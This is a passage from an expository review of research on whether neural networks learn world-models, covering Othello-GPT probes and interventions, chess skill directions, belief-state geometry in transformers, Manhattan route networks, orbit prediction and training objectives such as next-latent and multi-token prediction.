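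In the experiment by Richens and colleagues, recovery worked even though every agent failed some goals, which is a partial answer. Nayebi's average regret is a more general answer. Lu and colleagues propose a third, which is to certify single transitions instead of the whole environment. Their procedure checks the agent's choices on goals that isolate one transition, and guarantees an accurate estimate of that transition's probability only if the agent passes. The auditor needs to know the true probability or have a good measurement of it, so the procedure suits simulators and test sites better than the open world.

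They tested it in a maze with 625 locations, using agents that planned with an incomplete model. When they put a key and a door at certified transitions, the agents fetched the key and opened the door by nearly the best route. When they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification, the agents wandered and often got stuck in loops. These agents too had explicit models from the start. Still, one would expect a patchy model if tasks force agents to learn only the distinctions they test, with good accuracy at the bottlenecks that success depends on and little elsewhere.

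### Whether intervention tests are circular

Richens and colleagues also object to intervention tests. They argue that experimenters who expect a network to behave sensibly after an edit to its activations are assuming that it can adapt to changes in its environment. By the 2024 theorem, an agent that can do this already has a causal world-model, so the experimenters risk assuming what they set out to prove.

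The objection is weaker against experiments that succeed than against those that fail. An experimenter who edits the apparent colour of an Othello disc doesn't have to assume that the network's moves will suit the altered board. If they do, that is a finding, because the network could have responded with nonsense. If it does respond with nonsense, it may still have a good model of the board but be unable to cope with an unnatural edit. The experimenter would then need that assumption about its moves to conclude that the model was missing.

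Recovering a world-model from behaviour has a similar limitation, as Richens and colleagues recognise. If an agent has an accurate model but plans badly with it, its choices will look like those of an agent with a poor model, though a probe might still find the information. Lu and colleagues prove that when an agent performs badly, one can construct a different environment in which the same behaviour would count as competent. An investigator therefore needs evidence beyond the agent's choices, such as its internals, to tell whether it plans badly with a correct model or plans well with a wrong one.

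## Why predicting the next move or word can require tracking hidden state

The theorems above concern agents with many goals. A network trained by prediction has only one task, but that task can still favour representing something that never appears in the data. The best-studied example is predicting moves in the board game Othello.

### Othello from a list of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the same colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A transcript of a game lists only the squares played, for example "C5, C4, F3, E6", and leaves out the colour of each disc and which discs changed colour.

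Compare that opening with "C5, E6, F3, C4". In both, Black has played C5 and F3, and White has played C4 and E6. But White's moves flip different discs because they come in a different order, so D4 and E5 each end up a different colour in the two games. Black may then play E3 but not F5 after the first opening, and F5 but not E3 after the second. A rule based only on which squares each player has chosen can't distinguish the two games.

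If the players choose at random among legal moves, the best prediction gives each legal move the same probability. Black has five legal moves after the first opening and seven after the second. If the two openings are equally common and a network can't distinguish them, its best prediction is the average of the two, which gives illegal moves 21% of the probability after the first opening and 10% after the second. A network could memorise openings this short, but there are far too many complete games to memorise.

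In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, now called Othello-GPT, on this task. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, passes a sequence through a fixed stack of layers. Othello-GPT's training data were 20 million games of random legal moves. Each square was a word in a vocabulary of 60, and nothing in the input indicated that C4 is next to C5. On new games, its top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. A second network was trained without any games that opened with C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, so it can't have been recalling whole games.

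The team then tested whether probes could recover the board state from the model's activations. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong in every layer, while a small two-layer network used as a probe got only 1.7% wrong. The same kind of probe got about 26% wrong on an untrained Othello-GPT, so the probe wasn't computing the board by itself.

To test whether the network used this information, the team adjusted the activations until the probe decoded a board with one disc changed. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12. The edits also worked on boards that no legal game can reach, where the network could not have memorised what to play. On those boards, the average fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06.

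### Mine and yours

Linear probes had failed because of the labels they were trained to predict. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to classify each square as empty, occupied by the player about to move, or occupied by the opponent. These probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly. Linear probes trained to classify squares as black, white or empty reached only 75%, compared with 62% for always guessing each square's most common state at that point in the game.

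The network represents a disc as "mine" or "yours", so the same activation means "black" on Black's turns and "white" on White's. A weighted sum of activations can't adjust for this reversal between turns, but a small network can. This representation suits the task because the rule for legal moves is the same for both players when stated in terms of "mine" and "yours".

The result also made interventions simpler. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc's owner by adding a single direction to the activations, which left 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Erasing a disc left 0.02 errors. Since a linear probe is too simple to compute the flips itself, and the edits change the model's moves as expected, there is good evidence that Othello-GPT has a world-model that is both learned and causal. This world-model represents the state of the board, but these experiments don't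 show that Othello-GPT can use the rules to look ahead.

Later experiments tested whether the result held for other networks. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. When trained on the full set of random games, all seven made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. When trained on only 2 million games, they made illegal moves 8% to 17% of the time, so even when a task rewards tracking the board, models need a lot of data to make legal moves reliably. When the fully trained models had to predict two moves in a row, their error rates rose to between 3% and 6%.

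Yuan and Søgaard looked for a linear map that would align one model's internal features with another's, rather than using probes. They report up to 99% accuracy without giving the procedure any matched examples, and consider this stronger evidence than the earlier probes. The result shows that different models learn similar features. However, the features could be similar because both models learned the same statistics about moves, so the interventions remain better evidence that the features represent the board.

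*MetaOthello* (2026) made the task harder by training networks on mixtures of Othello variants with different rules. Linear probes could still read the board for each variant, though less accurately than in networks trained on a single game.

### Chess and the strength of the players

Random games contain no strategy, so a predictor needs only the board, whereas moves in human games also depend on the players' strategy. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two networks to predict the next character in 16 million games from the website Lichess, written in ordinary chess notation. The larger network made legal moves 99.8% of the time. All 100 games in a sample of its play had departed from the training data by the tenth turn.

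A linear probe on this network's activations correctly identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, compared with 74.7% for a probe on an untrained network. Karvonen then removed the representation of the piece that the network was about to move from the activations, without changing the transcript. This raised the share of the network's moves that were legal on a board without that piece from 41% to 92%. The edit also blurred the network's representation of other pawns, which may be one reason it didn't always work.

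The players' skill is a second hidden fact, and estimating it improves predictions when the data mix strong and weak players. Suppose half the players are strong and blunder on 5% of their moves, while the rest are weak and blunder on 30%. In the current position, a strong player would find the best move 90% of the time and a weak one 50%. A predictor that ignores skill should give the best move a probability of 70%. But if the player has made ten moves without a blunder, the chance that they are strong is about 95%, and a predictor that estimates skill should give the best move 88%. If three of those ten moves were blunders, the chance that the player is strong falls to 4%, and the predictor should give the best move only 52%.

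Players of different strength can reach the same position, so the board alone doesn't determine the best prediction of the next move. If all the players were equally strong, past blunders would provide no information about skill, and there would be no reason to track them.

Karvonen's probes distinguished players with an Elo rating (the standard measure of chess strength) below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy. Probes on an untrained network reached 69.3%, so some of that accuracy came from the moves and the probe alone. Karvonen also subtracted the network's average activations in weak players' games from those in strong players' games, and used the resulting "skill" direction to intervene on the network. When games began with 20 random moves, the network beat the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish 17% of the time. Adding a skill direction raised this to 43%. In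 normal games, subtracting it reduced the win rate from 70% to 12%.

Karvonen suggests that a random opening looks like weak players' play, so the network predicts more weak moves. If so, the network could have played better chess than it did. A direction made from averages may also reflect other differences between strong and weak players' games, such as their favourite openings.

### Belief states in a three-state process

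A transcript determines the chess position but only gives evidence about the players' skill. For skill, the best a predictor can do is keep a belief state, which assigns a probability to each possible skill level. To test whether transformers keep belief states, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained them on a hidden Markov process, which moves at random between hidden states and produces a visible symbol at each step.

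Their process has three hidden states and three letters. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.9, or moves to one of the other two with probability 0.05 each. It then produces the letter that belongs to its new state with probability 0.85, or either of the other letters with probability 0.075 each. An observer who starts with no information and sees "A" followed by "B" should update as follows:

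| Step | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| After seeing "A" | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Carried forward one step | 0.773 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| Multiplied by the chance of "B" | 0.058 | 0.097 | 0.009 |
| Rescaled to add up to one | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |

Given this belief, the chance that the next letter is "B" is 50%, compared with 76% after "BB". A rule based only on the last letter would give 67% in both cases.

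A belief about three possible states can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each new letter an observer sees maps the whole triangle into a smaller region nearer one corner. The next letter shrinks the result again, so the beliefs the observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern made of ever smaller distorted copies of itself.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on the letters alone, then fitted a linear map from its 64 final activations to the correct beliefs. The mapped points reproduced the fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and it also appeared when they fitted the map to a fifth of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs so that they no longer matched the inputs, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the fitting procedure alone had not created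 the pattern.

However, the belief states of this process are a linear function of the correct probabilities for the next letter, so a network that represented only those probabilities would produce the same fractal. Shai, Marzen and colleagues therefore used a second process, which generates two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. For an observer who knows that a new group of three has just begun, the first bit doesn't change the probabilities for the second, but it helps determine the third.

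The network's activations kept such distinctions. Distances between belief states accounted for 95% of the variation in distances between the network's representations of them, while distances between next-bit predictions accounted for 31%. The beliefs could be read only from all the layers together.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues explain that information with no effect on the next symbol may affect a later one, so a network that discards it will eventually predict worse. For a recurrent network, which carries a single summary forward from step to step, this follows from a theorem. They acknowledge that the implication is less obvious for transformers, which can look back at earlier symbols and so could in principle recover the information later. They also cite a transformer that Rick Goldstein built by hand to solve the bit task perfectly without a linear map of the beliefs, so the task doesn't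 require this form of representation, even though training produced it.

### From toy processes to language models

*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports that the same geometry appears in recurrent networks as well as transformers. To study data more like text, which reflects many hidden facts at once, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, ran five processes side by side and combined their outputs into a single symbol. A joint belief about all five processes needs $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions, while five separate beliefs need $5 \times 2 = 10$.

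The trained transformers used about 10 dimensions, including larger ones that had room for all 242. When the processes depended on each other in ways that made separate beliefs less accurate, the networks still learned separate beliefs first and added dimensions later in training. The form of a representation therefore depends partly on how easy it is to learn, as well as on how well it scores.

In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) hid a variable in ordinary prose. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and the active one lasted about 20 tokens on average before changing to one of its two neighbours. A small transformer trained on the documents was given no information about the ring, but a linear probe on its activations identified the active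 direction 58% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance and 76% for an ideal observer with full access to the writing model.

The probe accounted for 49% of the variation in the ideal observer's beliefs, compared with 41% for a control network trained on text in which the direction could jump anywhere. The two networks did equally well up to the first change of direction in each document, so the first network's advantage seems to come from learning which changes were possible. But most of the tracking needed only the evidence in recent words.

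Large language models can also track a process that first appears in their prompt. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov processes, most of them newly designed. At the best layer, linear probes accounted for 83% to 99% of the variation in the correct beliefs about the hidden state. When the team replaced one belief in the activations with another, the models' predictions moved towards those that fit the new belief. Inserting a random belief did not have this effect.

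A belief includes the information needed to predict the next letter, and that information alone could explain the change these interventions produced. Balcells and colleagues say it is unresolved whether the rest of the belief influences later predictions. One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, also typically predicted only about as well as a rule based on the last four letters or so, even though its activations contained more information than that.

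### Many local rules

A network can represent the board correctly but compute it with many special-case rules. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin and colleagues, 2024) argues that Othello-GPT does this. For example, when a player has just taken A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, one rule marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to that player. The rule is wrong if some of those discs were never trapped, and later layers have to correct the error.

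Lin and colleagues also found individual neurons that respond to specific arrangements of discs that make a given move legal. Together, such neurons in three of the layers detect 75% of the 1,036 arrangements that can make a move legal. Other neurons respond mainly to the move number, which helps predict legal moves because corner squares are almost never legal early in the game.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search by trying to predict each neuron's activation from a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board. This worked well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer. Switching off the neurons for one board arrangement damaged predictions that depended on that arrangement roughly five to ten times as much as predictions that depended on a different one. But the damage was often incomplete, and more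 than half of the layer's neurons didn't fit a short rule, so the network must also use other mechanisms.

These findings count against the idea that Othello-GPT runs one compact algorithm. They are much weaker evidence against a board representation, because the rules for legal moves take the contents of squares as inputs. Singh and colleagues' questions worked about as well with the board read from the network's activations as with the true board. A neuron can detect that D1 is "theirs" and E2 is "mine" only if an earlier part of the network has computed the contents of those squares.

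Commenters on Lin and colleagues' post added that any fast parallel computation looks like many local checks. The obvious way to work out the board is to replay the game, which can take 60 sequential steps, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers. It also can't update the finished board from the previous move, because that board becomes available only in a late layer, when the current one should already be complete. Making partial guesses and correcting them in later layers may be close to the best such a network can do.

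However, the network has to learn similar rules separately for different parts of the board, and it occasionally makes errors that a simple program would not. How much this matters depends on how well the training games cover the possible positions. Vafa and colleagues found that Othello-GPT almost always played legally after they forced it into unexpected moves, but a version trained on championship games failed immediately.

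Simpler rules can be enough to predict legal moves late in an Othello game, because more of the remaining empty squares are legal and the exact colours matter less. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the thirtieth move, Othello-GPT often computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board, and its internal representation of the board became less accurate. The network still used this representation, since editing it in late positions changed the predicted moves as expected. They couldn't determine whether the network tracked the board less accurately because its predictions depended on it less, or used other rules because the board had become harder to compute.

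### When histories need different predictions

The colours of Othello discs, the skill of chess players and the states of a hidden process all reward tracking for the same reason. Some histories look alike to a simple rule but call for different predictions. If $r(h)$ is everything that the rule takes from a history $h$, then relying on it increases the average prediction loss by at least

$$H(X \mid r(h)) - H(X \mid h),$$

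where $X$ is the next item and $H$ is the average uncertainty about it. The difference is zero if the rule already separates every pair of histories that need different predictions. For the two Othello openings, if they are equally common, it is about 0.33 bits. The average over all the training data also depends on how often such pairs occur, so training puts little pressure on a network to track a hidden fact that rarely changes what comes next.

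## When accurate prediction leaves the world-model incomplete

A network can predict almost perfectly with no information about the state, as Vafa and colleagues illustrate with a simplified game they call cumulative Connect-4. Two players take turns dropping discs into a grid with seven columns, and play continues until the grid is full, even if someone gets four in a row. A transcript lists the chosen columns, and the only illegal move is choosing a full column.

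Suppose each column of a seven-column board can hold 1,000 discs. A predictor that always gives every column a probability of one in seven contains no information about the board, yet all seven columns are legal moves on more than 99% of possible boards. Two boards might differ only in column 3, which has room for two more discs on the first board and ten on the second. Every column is a legal next move on both, so distinguishing them takes a sequence of at least three moves, such as "3, 3, 3", which is legal only on the second board.

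Vafa and colleagues prove that if a network's next-move predictions are exactly right after every legal sequence, the network also allows exactly the right longer sequences. But nearly correct next-move predictions don't guarantee a nearly correct representation of the state, so they designed two tests that compare longer continuations.

The compression test uses two sequences that lead to the same state. It samples 30 continuations from the network after the first sequence, then checks whether the network would accept each of them after the second. The network accepts a continuation if it gives every step a probability above 1%. The test is strict because a single rejection fails the pair. A network that rejected just 2.3% of continuations, spread evenly, would pass only about half the time.

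The distinction test uses two sequences that lead to different states. Some continuations, like "3, 3, 3" above, are legal from the first state but illegal from the second. Distinction recall is the share of these continuations that the network accepts after the first sequence and rejects after the second. Because the uninformed Connect-4 predictor treats all boards alike, it passes every compression test but has a distinction recall of zero.

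### Shortest routes and random walks

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to networks trained on routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. One dataset contained the shortest routes between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides. A second, "noisy" dataset contained the shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths to imitate traffic. The third contained random walks.

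| Training routes | Parameters | Tokens in dataset | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid routes with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 89 million | 0.12 billion | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Noisy shortest | 1.5 billion | 1.7 billion | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random walks | 1.5 billion | 4.7 billion | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

All three networks did well on the usual checks. Their top choice was almost always a legal turn, and a linear probe identified the current intersection at least 91% of the time. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new start and destination pairs.

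The difference appeared when the team forced the networks to take detours. The last column of the table gives the results when the team replaced a tenth of each network's turns with random legal ones. When they instead replaced three quarters of the turns with the legal turn the network ranked lowest, the random-walk network still completed about half of its routes, and the other two completed none.

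The same pattern appeared in Othello. A network trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression and 1.00 on distinction recall, while one trained on championship games scored 0.00 and 0.27. The championship network's trouble with unexpected moves, mentioned earlier, is consistent with these scores. When random legal moves replaced 10% of each network's own moves, only 5% of the championship network's games stayed fully legal, compared with 97% for the other network.

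A likely explanation is that training data from purposeful behaviour leaves out much of the world. Efficient drivers never turn away from their destination, so their routes, unlike random walks, don't show what happens after a wrong turn. A network can also often predict the next turn on these routes from the rough direction of the destination.

But the Manhattan comparison changed several things at once. The random-walk network was 17 times larger than the shortest-route network, and its dataset had about 40 times as many tokens. The noisy-route network was as large as the random-walk network and processed more tokens in total, because it went through its data five times instead of once. It still scored about as badly as the small shortest-route network, so size and length of training can't explain the gap. The number of distinct routes might, because the random-walk dataset was still nearly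 three times as large as the noisy-route dataset. Vafa and colleagues did not train networks of one size on equal numbers of tokens from each kind of route, which would have been the cleanest comparison.

The scoring also favours networks trained on random walks. A network that predicts efficient drivers well should give almost no probability to a legal turn that leads away from the destination, but the tests count any turn with a probability below 1% as rejected. Such a network could have a perfect street map and still score poorly on distinction recall. The same problem affects networks trained on championship Othello games, because strong players avoid many legal moves. The detour test is fairer in this respect, since it only requires the network's own choices to be legal. Its results show that the network trained on shortest routes is unreliable away from its usual routes, but they don't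 show how much of the map it contains.

### Losing track of position on a good map

Even the random-walk network failed half of its compression tests. Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by its routes, and it contained many impossible streets and flyovers. As a control, they added errors at the same rate to routes from the real map, and the resulting drawing was much more sensible. They concluded that the network's map was incoherent.

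In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the same network's activations and reached a different conclusion. They found a separate direction in the activations for each intersection. For 99.6% of intersections, they could use these directions to tell with at least 90% accuracy whether the taxi was there. They then edited the activations to place the taxi next to its destination, without changing the input. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, at least one such edit made the network choose the move that would reach the destination from the new position.

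They also looked for the streets inside the network. They inserted the activation direction for one intersection, gave the network a move, and measured which intersection's direction grew most afterwards. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of streets and in the top five for 93.3%. This is evidence of a dynamics model, which the Othello experiments didn't provide.

The network's errors came from losing track of the taxi's position. It has to represent more than 4,500 intersections in a small part of its activations, so the directions that represent them overlap. When the signal for the true position is weak, the signal for an overlapping intersection can become stronger, and the network then picks a move that is legal at that intersection. Many of these mix-ups still produce a legal move, because the directions that overlap most tend to belong to intersections with the same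 legal moves.

The signal was weakest when the taxi had already made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. Only 0.1% of positions in the training data met both conditions, compared with 5.4% in the test used for the map drawing. Training rides typically started 9 moves from the destination, while test rides typically started 32 moves away. So the training data covered the streets thoroughly but included few long journeys.

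Beckmann and colleagues also checked 146 pairs of routes from the compression test. The network failed on 94, but in all 146 its activations correctly encoded the intersection where both routes ended. Moving the destination further away, without changing the routes already driven, lowered the compression score from 0.983 to 0.167. A low score can therefore reflect the difficulty of the rest of the journey, even if the network represents two routes as ending in the same place.

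This is a strong reply to the claim that the random-walk network has an incoherent map. The network's errors would still matter in practice, since it made an illegal move on 8.5% of the long test rides. The detailed analysis also covers only the network with the most varied training data. The shortest-route network handled detours far worse, and its map may really be poor.

### Orbits without a law of gravity

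A street map is the only compact way to summarise which routes are possible in a city. In other domains, several different models can predict the same data. Johannes Kepler predicted the planets' positions by fitting their orbits to ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet,

$$F = \frac{G m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. Newton's law also applies to problems that Kepler's ellipses don't cover, such as the path of a planet that passes close to a second star.

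In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer trained to predict orbits would learn anything like Newton's law. They trained it on the successive coordinates of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. On new systems, its predictions accounted for nearly all the variation in the planets' positions ($R^2$ above 0.9999).

The team then trained the network further to output the force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best fitted its answers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all nonsensical, and three didn't include distance. A simple comparison model that received the true masses and positions gave the correct law every time.

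Part of this failure is unsurprising. The acceleration of a planet is the force divided by its own mass, so that mass cancels out:

$$a = \frac{F}{m_{\text{planet}}} = \frac{G m_{\text{sun}}}{r^2}.$$

The simulation left out the planets' pull on each other and treated the sun as fixed, so a planet's orbit didn't depend on its mass, and the network couldn't have learned the mass from orbits alone. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by giving the network the correct force at two moments in each test system, so that it only had to work out the effect of distance. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions do depend on both masses. The best-fitting formula was still wrong, so the missing information about mass can't fully explain the failure.

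### How the input and the attention window changed the result

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way the coordinates were encoded. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token. At the start of training, the network's representations of neighbouring bins were as unrelated as those of distant bins, and it learned the bins' order only roughly from the data. The best linear readout of a coordinate from the network's representation of its bin had an $R^2$ of 0.86, and points on a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. A network can't compute $1/r^2$ accurately when its distances are this distorted.

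In experiments on simple waves, Liu and colleagues found that using fewer bins or more data improved the spatial map, while widening the network soon stopped helping. Feeding in the coordinates as plain numbers removes the problem, but it lets small errors build up when the network predicts many steps ahead, because each prediction becomes part of the input for the next. Eventually the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training taught the network to correct such errors, and it then predicted better than the best version with bins.

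These networks still didn't represent forces precisely until the team also limited how far back they could look. Newton's law needs very little history, because a planet's next position depends only on its last two positions and the pull of the sun:

$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} + \mathbf{a}_t\,(\Delta t)^2.$$

For example, suppose a planet is in a circular orbit of radius 1, with $G m_{\text{sun}} = 1$ and a time step of 0.2. In one step it moves from (0.9801, −0.1987) to (1, 0), where its acceleration is (−1, 0). The formula gives its next position as (0.9799, 0.1987), and the true position is (0.9801, 0.1987).

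A linear probe recovered the force almost perfectly from networks given only the last two positions, with an $R^2$ of about 0.999. For networks given 100 positions, the $R^2$ was only about 0.9, and their activations instead encoded the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse, with an $R^2$ of about 0.998. The same kind of network could therefore resemble either Newton's approach or Kepler's, depending on how many past positions it was given.

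The networks with the longer window also predicted better, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise in any one of them. So in this task, accurate prediction favours fitting an ellipse over representing the force. Liu and colleagues got the force representation only by shortening the window, which withheld the points that made fitting an ellipse the better method.

Their data also made the Newtonian method easier. Every orbit had the same value of $G m_{\text{sun}}$, so the method needed only two positions. In the earlier study the sun's mass varied, so a network would have needed at least a third position to infer the strength of the pull. Their evidence also comes only from linear probes, so it doesn't show that the network uses the force.

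### Enough of the board for legal moves

In their 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues also took networks trained to predict Othello moves and trained them further to output the whole board. The predicted boards often contained mistakes, but the legal moves on a mistaken board frequently matched those on the true board exactly. The networks had recovered enough of the board to determine the legal next moves.

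They tested this more generally by assigning each board a random label of 0 or 1, training a network further on 100 labelled games, and looking at how it labelled other games. A network that relied on the board would give the same label to any two games that had reached the same position, but the networks often gave such games different labels. The networks were also more likely to give two different boards the same label if those boards allowed the same next moves.

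The labelling test, unlike the accurate probes of Othello-GPT, measures which similarities the network relies on when it learns something new from a few examples, so the two results do not conflict. Grouping boards by their legal moves is a natural result of training that rewards only predicting the next move. The overlapping intersections in the Manhattan network show a similar grouping.

Sometimes the world-model lacks a rule that connects one transition to another. In a world where every move has an opposite, a network trained on "north from A leads to B" could infer that south from B leads back to A. *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (2026) trained transformers to predict the next state in such a world and held back some of the reverse moves. The networks learned every transition in their training data, but got at most 0.4% of the held-back ones right, which is no better than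 chance. Larger networks, larger worlds and longer training made no difference. Training the same network on the same paths to compose transitions, instead of predicting each one separately, raised its score to 97%. The data therefore contained enough information to infer the missing moves, but training on separate predictions did not lead the network to infer them.

### Why attention weakens the pressure to summarise

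The type of network also matters. One version of the labelling test used a line of five positions and scored networks on whether they gave the same label to sequences that ended in the same place. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, a transformer scored 0.48 and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, scored 0.78.

Unlike a recurrent network, a transformer can look back at earlier items through a mechanism called *attention*. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that this ability removes the pressure to compress the past into a state.

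The previous section described a process whose third bit depends on whether the first two differ. A transformer can predict the second bit of this process without recording the first in its final activations. Once the second bit arrives, the transformer can use attention to retrieve the first and compare the two.

Teoh and colleagues restore the pressure with an extra training goal. Let $h_t$ be the transformer's final activations after $t$ items, and $x_{t+1}$ the next item. They train a small second network $g$ alongside the transformer so that

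$$g(h_t, x_{t+1}) \approx h_{t+1}.$$

The small network $g$ has no access to the earlier items. In the example, $h_2$ must reflect whether the first two bits differ, because it determines the prediction of the third. Since $g$ computes $h_2$ from only $h_1$ and the second bit, the transformer has to store the first bit in $h_1$, before that bit affects any prediction.

Teoh and colleagues prove that if this goal and ordinary next-item prediction are both met exactly, $h_t$ is a belief state, meaning it contains everything in the past that bears on the future. This is because the activations $h_t$ give the probabilities for $x_{t+1}$, then $h_t$ and $x_{t+1}$ together give $h_{t+1}$, which gives the probabilities for the item after that, and so on to the end of the sequence. The theorem doesn't guarantee a compact summary, since a copy of the whole history would also meet both conditions.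 Compactness has to come from the limited size of $h_t$ and the simplicity of $g$.

They tested the method on the Manhattan random walks, training for six passes over the data because performance had not leveled off after one. Ordinary next-turn prediction scored 0.65 on compression and the new method scored 0.71. With random detours on 75% of turns, the new method raised the share of valid routes from 85% to 95%. Its activations used about 53 dimensions, compared with 160. The new method improved compression by only 0.06, whereas ordinary prediction scored 0.15 higher than the 0.50 that Vafa and colleagues got with a single pass. Some of what looked like a limit of next-token prediction may therefore have been due to too little training.

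The evidence that $g$ can learn a reusable rule is clearer. Teoh and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to track how a series of 12 shuffles rearranges five objects. The transformer failed on longer series, with or without the extra goal, but the small network $g$, working by itself from the first step, was still more than 95% accurate on series of 36 shuffles.

The extra goal helped little on ordinary text. A language model with 1.3 billion parameters became slightly worse at predicting the next word, and its average score on a set of standard tests rose from 58.8% to at most 59.2%.

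### Predicting several steps ahead

A simpler change is to train the network to predict several future items at once. This encourages it to represent facts that matter only later, and it tends to make the network represent histories similarly when they lead to the same future. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) found that it can also make the network represent less precisely which moves are possible.

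They show why with two routes, A→C→E and B→D→E. A network that predicts one step ahead learns that A leads to C. If it also predicts two steps ahead, it must learn that A leads to E two steps later. Since both C and D lead to E, moving from A towards either of them makes E a more likely prediction, so training strengthens the link from A to D even though neither route contains that link.

In larger random networks of nodes, the effect was small. Predicting four steps ahead instead of one lowered the probability that the neural network gave to legal moves from 99.5% to 98.5%. Zhong and colleagues reduced the damage by also training the neural network's forecasts to match the activations it would have after actually taking the intermediate steps, which is close to the idea behind next-latent prediction.

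They then trained networks on the Manhattan shortest routes. Compression rose from 0.108 with ordinary prediction to 0.143 with the best variant, while distinction recall stayed near 0.2. With detours on 1% of turns, the share of routes that survived rose from 69% to 73%. All these figures are far below those for any network trained on random walks. The scoring problem described earlier applies here too, but a better objective clearly did little to make up for data that never showed what happens after a wrong turn.

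### Learning the rules of a new environment

Manhattan has one street map, so a network can store it in its parameters during training. A network that moves between environments with different rules can memorise the environments in its training data and use recent observations to recognise which one it is in. Alternatively, it can use those observations to learn the current environment's rules afresh. *Context and Diversity Matter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines which task demands lead to each approach.

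Their mathematical analysis sets an upper limit on each method's error. If a network only recognises familiar environments, its error in a new one includes the difference between that environment and the closest one it has memorised, and more observations can't remove this difference. If it learns from its observations, the limit on its error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of observations. Halving the limit therefore takes four times as many observations, and complex environments need more to begin with. As a result, memorising is better when there are few environments, but learning becomes better as their number grows.

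Wang and colleagues tested this first on a cart that balances a pole. Gravity, the masses and the length of the pole varied between environments. A network trained on four environments predicted well in those four but badly in others. A copy of that network saved before training had finished did worse on the familiar environments but better on new ones, which suggests that the network memorised more as training went on. A network trained on 8,000 environments from a narrow range did about as well as one trained on 16 from a wide range. Both did much worse than a network trained on 8,000 from the wide range, so the number of environments and the differences between them both mattered.

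A second experiment used first-person views of randomly generated mazes. Every dataset contained 320 million images, so this comparison avoids the difference in data quantity that complicated the Manhattan results. The team varied the number of mazes and the length of each recording, then measured how well the networks predicted the next image after 10,000 steps in a maze. A score increase of 3 decibels means about half the squared error.

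| Mazes in training | Steps per recording | Score in familiar mazes | Score in new mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 100 | 21.77 | 19.63 |
| 128 | 10,000 | 26.00 | 21.52 |
| 32,000 | 100 | 20.48 | 20.31 |
| 32,000 | 10,000 | 25.05 | 24.65 |

Networks predicted well in new mazes only when they were trained on both many mazes and long recordings. A network trained on few mazes could do well by memorising them, and one trained on short recordings never had the chance to benefit from observations made thousands of steps earlier. When the team shuffled some of the past observations, predictions worsened more for the network trained on 32,000 mazes than for the one trained on 128, as expected if the former had been learning each maze's layout from those observations.

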